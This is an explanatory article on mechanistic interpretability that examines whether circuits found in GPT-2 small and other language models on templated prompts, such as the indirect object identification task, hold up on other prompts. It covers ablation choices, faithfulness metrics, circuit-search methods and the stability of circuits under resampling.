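# Do circuits found on templated prompts hold up on other prompts?

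## What is a circuit, and how is one found and scored on templated prompts?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network computes its answers by examining its internal activity. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Nobody can yet describe all of a language model's machinery at once, so researchers pick one narrow behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, and search for the small part of the network that accounts for the behaviour on those prompts. The prompts usually come from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places and objects. A circuit that passes its tests on such prompts may describe how the model does the task in general, or only how it handles that kind of sentence.

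### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and copies in a mixture of information from the positions with high weight, which it is said to "attend" to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

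Since every component adds to the same stream, the input of any component is the sum of the outputs of the earlier ones. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one, and interfere with a single edge while leaving the others alone. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most. It is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The number of edges is high partly because each head has three inputs, one each for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys together set the attention weights, and the values determine what the head copies.

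### The indirect object task and its circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies indirect object identification (IOI), which means predicting the name of the person who receives something. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The subject's name occurs twice in the prompt, and the indirect object's name, which is the right answer, occurs once. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference (the score for the correct name minus the score for the wrong one) of 3.56.

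Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 templates. A typical one is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where A is the indirect object and B is the repeated subject. The names are in the order BABA, as in the John-and-Mary sentence above. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA, so each template has two versions. Names come from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects come from a short list of common words. Every filler is exactly one token long.

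The 15 templates produce many prompts from only a few sentence patterns. One template with one name order allows 9,900 ordered pairs of different names, even before the place and object vary. But 13 of the templates end with one person giving a thing to another, the other two end with one person saying something to another after an argument, and six open with the word "Then".

A companion set, the ABC prompts, fills the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, these prompts have no single right answer. The experiments below use them only as a source of replacement activations.

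The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues describe it as running a three-step algorithm: identify all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the John-and-Mary prompt, the duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and write a signal into the stream that this name has already occurred. The induction heads detect the repeat indirectly. Previous token heads have copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and". The induction heads attend from the second "John" to that "and", and their output both points to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat.

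The remaining steps happen at the last token of the prompt. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and move the signal from there into the queries of the three name mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, so they mostly copy "Mary".

Two further classes of head complicate this account. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and so lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that they help the model hedge its predictions. Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name, but they start doing so when an experimenter disables the ordinary name movers. Disabling all three ordinary name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%.

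The three-step algorithm also leaves out position. Wang and colleagues separated the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on into two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first occurs. They could approximate the logit difference as 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), with each signal at +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

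"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports other gaps. It studied only attention heads and left every MLP running. It also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found groups for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit's 26 heads do not cover.

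### Switching off the rest of the model

To show that a circuit suffices, a researcher ablates every component outside it, which means replacing each component's activation with another value so that it no longer carries information about the current prompt. The replacement value can come from several sources.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

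Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts rather than the IOI prompts themselves. One name repeats in every IOI prompt, so an average over those prompts would have preserved that information, which the circuit is supposed to compute. They averaged separately for each template because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

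Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a run on a single other prompt, usually a "corrupted" version of the original with a small edit that changes the answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so the model assigns "John" and "Mary" about equal probability. Many papers call this activation patching.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation leave in place whatever the original and replacement prompts have in common. So a circuit can pass such a test without containing the parts of the model that make it produce a name at all. The same circuit can also score quite differently depending on the type of ablation. A researcher can ablate a whole component, which changes the input of everything downstream, or a single edge,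 which changes only what one component receives from another.

### Two formulas for faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers compute it in two main ways. The simpler one is a plain ratio:

faithfulness = (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model)

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit on 200 ordinary IOI prompts. The model's logit difference was 3.484 and the circuit's was 3.119, so faithfulness was 3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895. Wang and colleagues had reported the same kind of result as a gap. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's value.

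The normalised version also takes account of how the model does with nothing left in the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen score, usually the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the empty model, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) both use this form.

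The two formulas agree when the empty circuit scores zero, but often it doesn't. If the replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt with the opposite answer, the empty circuit will favour the wrong answer and its logit difference will be negative. For example, if the model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.0 and the empty circuit −2.5, the plain ratio is 2.0 / 3.5, or 0.57, and the normalised score is 4.5 / 6.0, or 0.75. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper used.

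Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Ablating everything outside the circuit also removes components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, so the circuit can outperform the full model. The ratio also rises when the model does worse on some set of prompts and the circuit does not, as Nainani and colleagues saw on altered IOI prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, so 1.3 is as far off as 0.7. The plain ratio falls below 0 when the circuit ranks the wrong name first, and the normalised score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty baseline.

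Mueller and colleagues argue that people have used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help performance, and finding every part that affects it, including harmful ones. They propose a measure for each, both based on the normalised score at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The measure for the first goal is the area under the curve of score against circuit size, where higher is better. The measure for the second is the area between that curve and the line at 1, where 0 is best.

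Some methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's and the circuit's probabilities over all possible next tokens, rather than just the two candidate answers. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

### How the search methods choose edges

All the common methods use a discovery set of prompt pairs, each with a clean prompt and a corrupted or ABC counterpart. They differ in how they estimate the damage from cutting an edge.

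Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit manually, using path patching. The researcher chooses a sending head and a receiver, such as the model's output. The model runs on the clean prompt with the sender's activation taken from the ABC prompt and all other heads frozen at their clean values, so the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. A final run gives the receiver this altered input and recomputes everything after it. The researcher measures the average change in logit difference over more than 200 prompt pairs, keeps the senders with large effects, makes them the new receivers, and works backwards towards the input. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. Their corrupted prompts change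 the start year's last two digits to 01, and their circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates this backward walk. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that starts at the output and tries each incoming edge in turn. It replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted one and computes the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the discovery set. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Testing every edge is slow, and in one of the paper's experiments the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result.

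Edge attribution patching (EAP), described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), replaces those thousands of tests with estimates based on gradients. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the score, which is how steeply the score responds to a small change in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this product for every edge. EAP averages the absolute values over the prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages. On a task about Python code, the EAP scores correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27), though EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did overall.

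EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, fixes one weakness of EAP. EAP can score an important edge near zero because the gradient is flat at the clean prompt, even though swapping the activation all the way would change the answer. EAP-IG (IG for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, five in their experiments. Hanna and colleagues then built circuits by a greedy search over the scored edges and deleted any component left without an input or an output. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) still counts EAP-IG among the leading gradient-based methods.

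*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search as a training problem. Edge Pruning gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 passes the clean activation, 0 passes the corrupted one, and anything between passes a blend. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers on the discovery set while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective combines the circuit's KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the number of remaining edges down to a target. After training, the method keeps only the edges whose numbers are above a cut-off, such as 0.5. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, the resulting circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those of the next-best method and matched the model equally well.

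All of these methods combine results from many prompts into one average or one objective and produce a single list of edges. Rai and colleagues describe the current routine as scoring every edge on every prompt, averaging the scores, and keeping the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. They measure that faithfulness on prompts outside the discovery set, but Bhaskar and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples used to find them.

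### Comparing two circuits

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, if one circuit has edges a, b, c and d, and another has c, d and e, they share two of five distinct edges, so the index is 2/5 = 0.4. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits.

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 edges have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared. A high overlap also doesn't show that two circuits work equally well. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both picked out most of the components in circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

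### Why researchers use templates

A template lets the researcher control exactly what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and the same prompt about Joe Biden. Patching between the two picks out the components that handle the difference between the two people. It misses those that detect that the prompt is about a political leader or that the answer is a country, because both prompts have these features. Heimersheim and Nanda state that the result does not show how the model behaves on other prompts.

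EAP and EAP-IG subtract one prompt's activations from those of its paired prompt, position by position, so the two need the same number of tokens and the same target position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, states this requirement explicitly. When a method scores edges separately at each position and averages over many prompts, all the prompts must also align token by token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) calls that assumption impractical for most datasets, but prompts from a single template with one-token fillers satisfy it automatically. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend making corrupted prompts by swapping the key words for similar ones of equal length. They also tested adding random noise to the key words, which seems to push the model into states it would not normally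 enter.

Templated prompts also have a known answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing IOI, since a one-token answer makes success easy to score. A known wrong answer is also needed to compute the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference to the probability of the right answer, which can overlook components that hurt performance. Conmy and colleagues argue that a narrow task is also easier to interpret than a vaguer behaviour produced by a mix of circuits.

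Several other tasks have become standard for the same reasons:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | any number from 42 to 99 |
| Docstring | a Python function with arguments that include state, size and shape, then documentation that has covered state and size | shape |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |
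| Entity binding | "The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the" | pen |

The prompts vary more in some of these tasks than in others. The original greater-than prompts come from a single sentence template with 120 interchangeable nouns. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues drew 2,000 examples from an existing dataset with varied sentence structures, and they warn that this variety might make the task harder.

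## How can a circuit come to fit its prompts instead of the task?

A circuit search gets all its information about a task from the discovery set. If every prompt in that set comes from a few templates that start with "Then", the search can't distinguish components that find the indirect object in general from components that find it only in sentences starting with "Then". Researchers often call it overfitting when a circuit does well on the prompts used to find it and worse on new ones.

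### Three meanings of overfitting

People use the word for three different problems, and a fix for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar is fitting noise. A discovery set of 200 prompts is a small sample of what its templates could produce, so an edge's average score on it will be a little off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the quantity that a search is really after as

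μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Here S(e, x, x′) is the change in the model's score on prompt x when edge e carries its activation from the corrupted prompt x′, and E is the average over all the prompt pairs that could occur. Nobody can compute that average, so the search uses the average over a sample and applies a rule to select edges. Some edges are therefore included or excluded by chance, which using more prompts from the same templates fixes.

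More prompts reduce sampling noise, but they don't help when the circuit fits something that every prompt of the template shares. In a BABA template, the second name is always the answer, so a circuit that only copied the second name would be right even on a million such prompts. The model might have a general procedure for finding the unrepeated name, and the search might have kept only the part these prompts need. Only prompts that change the shared feature can reveal this problem.

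A circuit may also be correct for its prompts while the model works differently on others. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, ABBA and BABA. One of the name mover heads appears in both groups but receives different signals in each. On BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the answer as the second item of a pair. On ABBA prompts, the answer comes first, and the head relies on more generic cues about repeated structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive.) It would be a mistake to call a circuit found on BABA prompts alone the circuit for IOI, even though it could describe those prompts perfectly well. "Overfitting" is a poor word for this mistake, since the search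 method is not at fault.

If faithfulness drops on fresh prompts from the same templates, noise is the likely cause. If it drops only on a new template, either of the other two problems could be the cause, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Small differences in score decide which edges stay

Most searches rank the edges by average score and keep the highest-scoring ones. A circuit with 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has about 325. The edges ranked 320th and 330th may have almost the same score, but the circuit includes the first and leaves out the second as irrelevant.

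An edge's average effect can shift between samples of prompts because the effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exact effects across prompts was often close to half the mean. For EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with 100 prompts it would be about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% or more for EAP. Two edges whose true averages are closer than that will often swap ranks when a researcher draws a new sample.

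Later steps of the search can magnify the change. In a greedy search, losing one edge can disconnect a component and so remove a chain of other edges. In ACDC, one early removal affects every later comparison. Measured overlap between circuits from resampled prompts is often low, and some researchers now design their methods to account for this. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) uses bootstrapping (redrawing the sample many times with replacement) to pick out edges whose scores are consistent.

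Circuits with different edges can still perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the results held across separate draws of prompts, with transfer ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 between draws. Swapping one edge for another can have little effect if the two carry much the same information or if both contribute very little. Noise in the ranking is therefore a bigger problem for identifying which edges matter than for finding a small subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour.

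### What the replacement values leave in place

A replacement activation from the same template differs from the original only where the prompts differ, usually in the names. Both prompts have the same syntax and word positions, so the swap leaves that information intact.

A component that handles only this shared information has the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, and since the change is zero, the score is zero however much the model depends on the component. Direct patching also has no effect, because it replaces the component's output with an identical one. The search therefore drops the component.

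Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the grammar intact, which was reasonable because they wanted to study the circuit that picks between two names, not the parts of the model that parse English. But their 26 heads therefore depend on the rest of the model to supply the syntax, so they are not the whole mechanism.

Miller and colleagues show the effect in a case where the right answer is known. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the token positions, which it receives along an edge from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of that edge changes nothing, and a search based on resample ablation leaves the edge out. Zero ablation destroys the positions and breaks the program, so the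 zero-ablation circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search methods based on resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, which they took as correct, and the methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues changed the target to the resample-ablation circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

A test on a new template can miss this kind of gap. If the researcher also takes replacement values from the new template, the ablated components still supply the new sentence's syntax and word positions, so the circuit can score well without containing anything that handles them. Taking replacement values from a mixture of templates would make the test stricter, but it might also put a verb's activation where a name's belongs, and the circuit could then fail for reasons unrelated to indirect objects.

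### How far the IOI circuit's score moves

The published score of the IOI circuit is 87%. To get it, Wang and colleagues ablated heads outside the circuit, with means taken over about seven ABC prompts per template. In 2024, Miller and colleagues changed the details of this test one at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% |
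| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Use more ABC prompts to compute the mean | higher with each increase |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA | higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing one average by the other | much higher |

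Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including connections that the circuit is not supposed to contain. Ablating edges removes those extra connections too, so it is the test that best fits the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Under edge ablation, the isolated circuit's logit difference averaged close to 150% of the full model's, a much worse match than 87%.

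The rise with the number of ABC prompts probably happens because a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which can push the model towards particular wrong answers. A larger set averages these traces out. The replacement values are therefore estimates from a finite sample. The gap between BABA and ABBA means that the published 87% is an average over two groups of prompts that the circuit fits unequally well.

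Scores also varied widely between single prompts. The middle half of them spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute the outliers largely to division by small numbers. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives exactly 100%. The single-prompt scores are 75% and 300%, and the second is so high mainly because the model barely favours the right answer on that prompt. Across three tasks and two small models, Wu and colleagues found the worst scores on prompts where the model's behaviour was weak, although the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains most of the extreme values, but not the difference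 between ABBA and BABA, which also appears when one divides the averages.

Other later work has confirmed that the choice of replacement value affects both which circuit is found and how well a circuit scores when tested. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 small, and changed only the replacement values. The circuit found with mean ablation had a Jaccard index of 0.571 with the one found by patching from corrupted prompts, but only 0.298 with the one found using a separate mean for each position. In *CircuitKIT*, twelve circuits from several model families all scored at least 0.91 when tested by patching. With zeros as the replacement values, their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00, and both extremes were IOI circuits. These results support Miller and colleagues' argument that there is no best circuit for a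 set of prompts until the researcher specifies the ablation.

### Circuits tied to token positions

The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, which Wang and colleagues identified by role: the indirect object, the subject's first mention, the token after that, the subject's second mention, and the end of the prompt. The same circuit can therefore apply to all 15 templates, since each has exactly one token in each role.

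The greater-than prompts all have the same number of tokens, so a search on them can refer to positions by number. Adding one word, as in "The long war lasted from the year 1741", moves every later token along by one. A circuit defined by position number would then keep its edges active at the wrong tokens and ablate them at the right ones. Its score could drop sharply even if the model processed the longer sentence exactly as before. Defining positions by role handles such shifts better, but some tokens may not have a role. If a prompt mentions Mary twice, for example, the scheme has no role for her second mention.

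Most automatic methods avoid the problem by making one decision per edge and applying it at every position. This creates two other problems, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures for EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. First, an edge may help at one position and hurt at another, so its total effect can be close to zero. Preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to another subset of prompts changed 3.9%. Second, adding across positions favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any one position instead changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for a change of subset.

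Position-specific circuits can also be far smaller. On the greater-than task, they had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that don't distinguish between positions, and were about as faithful. So a researcher who wants a compact circuit has good reason to tie it to the layout of the prompts.

### Pooling several templates

Pooling prompts from several templates can help, because the peculiarities of each template sometimes average out. But averaging can also combine edges that don't belong together and hide edges that matter. The scores below, for an invented model with five edges, show how much each edge adds to the logit difference. A negative score means that the edge pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

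| Edge | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average | Average ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| b | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| d | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| e | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Suppose the search keeps the three edges with the largest absolute scores. It keeps edges a, b and d on template 1, and a, c and d on template 2. The two circuits share two of four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.5.

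The pooled average selects a, b and c. It leaves out d, which each template selects, because d's positive and negative effects cancel. It includes both b and c, although neither template depends much on both. Averaging the scores without their signs would select a, b and d, which is template 1's circuit. But c scores only 0.02 below b, so a slightly different sample could put c ahead, and the same procedure would then return template 2's circuit. Edge e is never selected, although it helps on both templates.

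If the effects add up and an empty circuit scores zero, the full model's logit difference is 2.62 on template 1 and 1.38 on template 2. Template 1's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.84 on template 1 and 0.22 on template 2. The pooled circuit of a, b and c scores 1.70 / 2.62 = 0.65 on template 1 and 1.56 / 1.38 = 1.13 on template 2. Its combined score of 3.26 / 4.00 = 0.815 looks reasonable but doesn't reflect how it does on either template.

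The table can't show whether b and c belong to two separate mechanisms or are two inputs to one. But Rai and colleagues did check that merging happens with mechanisms known to differ. They mixed prompts from two tasks and got a single circuit that was faithful to both.

### Dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong

Researchers often remove prompts on which the model fails. This is reasonable because it makes little sense to ask how a model does a task on a prompt where it fails, and a logit difference near zero makes the faithfulness ratio unstable. For one task that small models do badly, Hanna and colleagues excluded every prompt on which GPT-2 small's probability difference was below 0.1, which left 198 prompts. The greater-than experiment in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* used only prompts with valid predictions, and Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the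 model answered correctly.

How much such a filter removes depends on the prompts and on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name outscored the wrong one, and a filter using that test would have removed less than 1% of their prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the IOI prompts right, so a filter would have removed about a fifth of them.

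The filter is a problem because it selects on the outcome. Suppose an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on nine prompts out of ten and by 5 on the tenth, which is enough to flip the answer. Its average effect is −0.95. The filter removes the tenth prompt, which changes the average to −0.5, so the edge looks about half as harmful as it is and may fall below the cut-off. A circuit built this way is unlikely to reproduce the model's errors. If the model fails mostly on less common names or wordings, the filter can also remove some of the little variety the templates had.

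### Choosing the circuit by its score

Researchers usually choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness on the test prompts. If the target is 80%, finding that the circuit recovers 80% of the model's behaviour on those prompts mostly reflects the choice of target. Because researchers used the test prompts to choose the circuit's size, those prompts no longer provide an independent check.

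When a researcher can adjust only the circuit's size, the damage is probably small in most cases. But scores don't always improve steadily as a circuit grows. Wu and colleagues report that on one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.267 of a perfect score of 1, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. A researcher who stopped at the first good score would have chosen a circuit that scored well by luck. Wu and colleagues suggest judging each size by the worst score at that size or any larger one. Averages over many prompts should be much smoother, though the same problem can occur on a smaller scale.

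Methods that train a mask have far more freedom. Edge Pruning adjusts tens of thousands of mask values in GPT-2 small, and training can exploit any useful regularity in the discovery set, even one unrelated to the task. Some methods also learn the ablation values, which gives them more parameters to fit.

A target for the average score is also easier to reach than it sounds, because scores far above 1 on some prompts can offset scores far below 1 on others. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit whose scores vary widely results at least partly from this offsetting, and they ask researchers to report the worst case along with the average. The pooled circuit in the invented example would pass an 80% target even though it falls 35% short on one template and overshoots by 13% on the other.

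## Does a circuit hold on other prompts from the same templates?

The least demanding test of a circuit keeps the templates and changes only the names, places and objects that fill them. A researcher can repeat the search for a circuit on a new sample and compare the edges, or keep one circuit and score it on prompts outside its discovery set. Repeated searches often return noticeably different edges. Average scores hold up better, but they include prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

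### Repeating the search on new samples

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. To measure how much the circuits depend on the sample, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts and repeated the search on each. They also repeated it on new datasets from the same prompt generators and on paraphrased prompts.

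They report the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the mean circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The table shows their averages and the averages over only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover.

| Source of the new prompts | Jaccard index, as reported | Jaccard index, shared five | Circuit error, as reported | Circuit error, shared five |
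|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New data from the generator | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

In the reported averages, rewording the prompts surprisingly changes the circuit less than resampling them does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in meaning.

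The reported averages don't cover the same experiments. The bootstrap and generator averages cover eight combinations of model and task, but the paraphrase average covers only five, because the subject-verb prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Subject-verb circuits were very poor in both Llama models, with errors of 0.74 to 0.80, so leaving them out lowers the average error for paraphrases. In GPT-2 small, every search found the same single-edge subject-verb circuit, so the bootstrap and generator averages include an uninformative Jaccard index of 1.00. On the five shared combinations, paraphrases and new data from the generator produced almost the same error.

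The bootstrap still looks much worse on those five. Most of the difference in error comes from IOI in the two Llama models, where bootstrapped circuits had errors of 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.15 and 0.22 on new data. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits don't generalise well to small changes in the data. However, the circuits they found on the original IOI prompts, which had only seven edges each, already had errors of 0.65 and 0.69, so resampling hardly changed the error.

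A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size from the same source, so the two tests should have given similar results if the new datasets had matched the original in size and make-up. The gap probably reflects some other difference between the datasets, so it isn't good evidence that circuits survive rewording better than resampling.

The original circuit for GPT-2 small on IOI had 20 edges and an error of 0.11. The bootstrapped circuits had the same average error and a mean Jaccard index of 0.67, which is the index of two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. So roughly a fifth of the edges depended on the sample, and the circuits did equally well with or without them. The Llama models had lower indices on IOI, 0.39 and 0.34, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that larger models have less stable circuits. Circuit size could also explain part of the difference, because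 a few differing edges lower the index more in a small circuit. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 0.56.

The instability also has limits. In a separate experiment on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits while varying many search settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. So a small core recurred, and the circuits differed mostly in a few hundred marginal edges.

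### Scoring edges by conductance

A better scoring formula can reduce the dependence on the sample. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which changes one step of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. Let a(k) be the activation on an edge after k steps, and let g(k) be the gradient of the model's score with respect to that activation. With the sums running from k = 0 to K − 1, the two scores are:

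EAP-IG score = [a(K) − a(0)] × (1/K) × Σ g(k)

CEAP score = Σ g(k) × [a(k+1) − a(k)]

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, so every step has equal weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved during that step. (An activation is a list of numbers, and both methods add up the results over the list.)

Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second. The gradient is 0 during the first step and 2 during the second, so most of the rise doesn't affect the model's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1 and gives the edge a score of 1.0. CEAP gives it 0 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is what the activation contributed.

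Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output. EAP-IG can get the order wrong. In their counterexample, it ranks a branch that contributes 2/3 above one that contributes 1. A real transformer is more complicated than a sum of branches, although its residual stream adds up the outputs of its components.

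To test stability, they started with about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. They searched for circuits on each sample and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs at each circuit size. They also ran the searches separately for each template, because they had found different templates activate different circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five in the original EAP-IG experiments, so a coarse approximation is unlikely to explain the difference.

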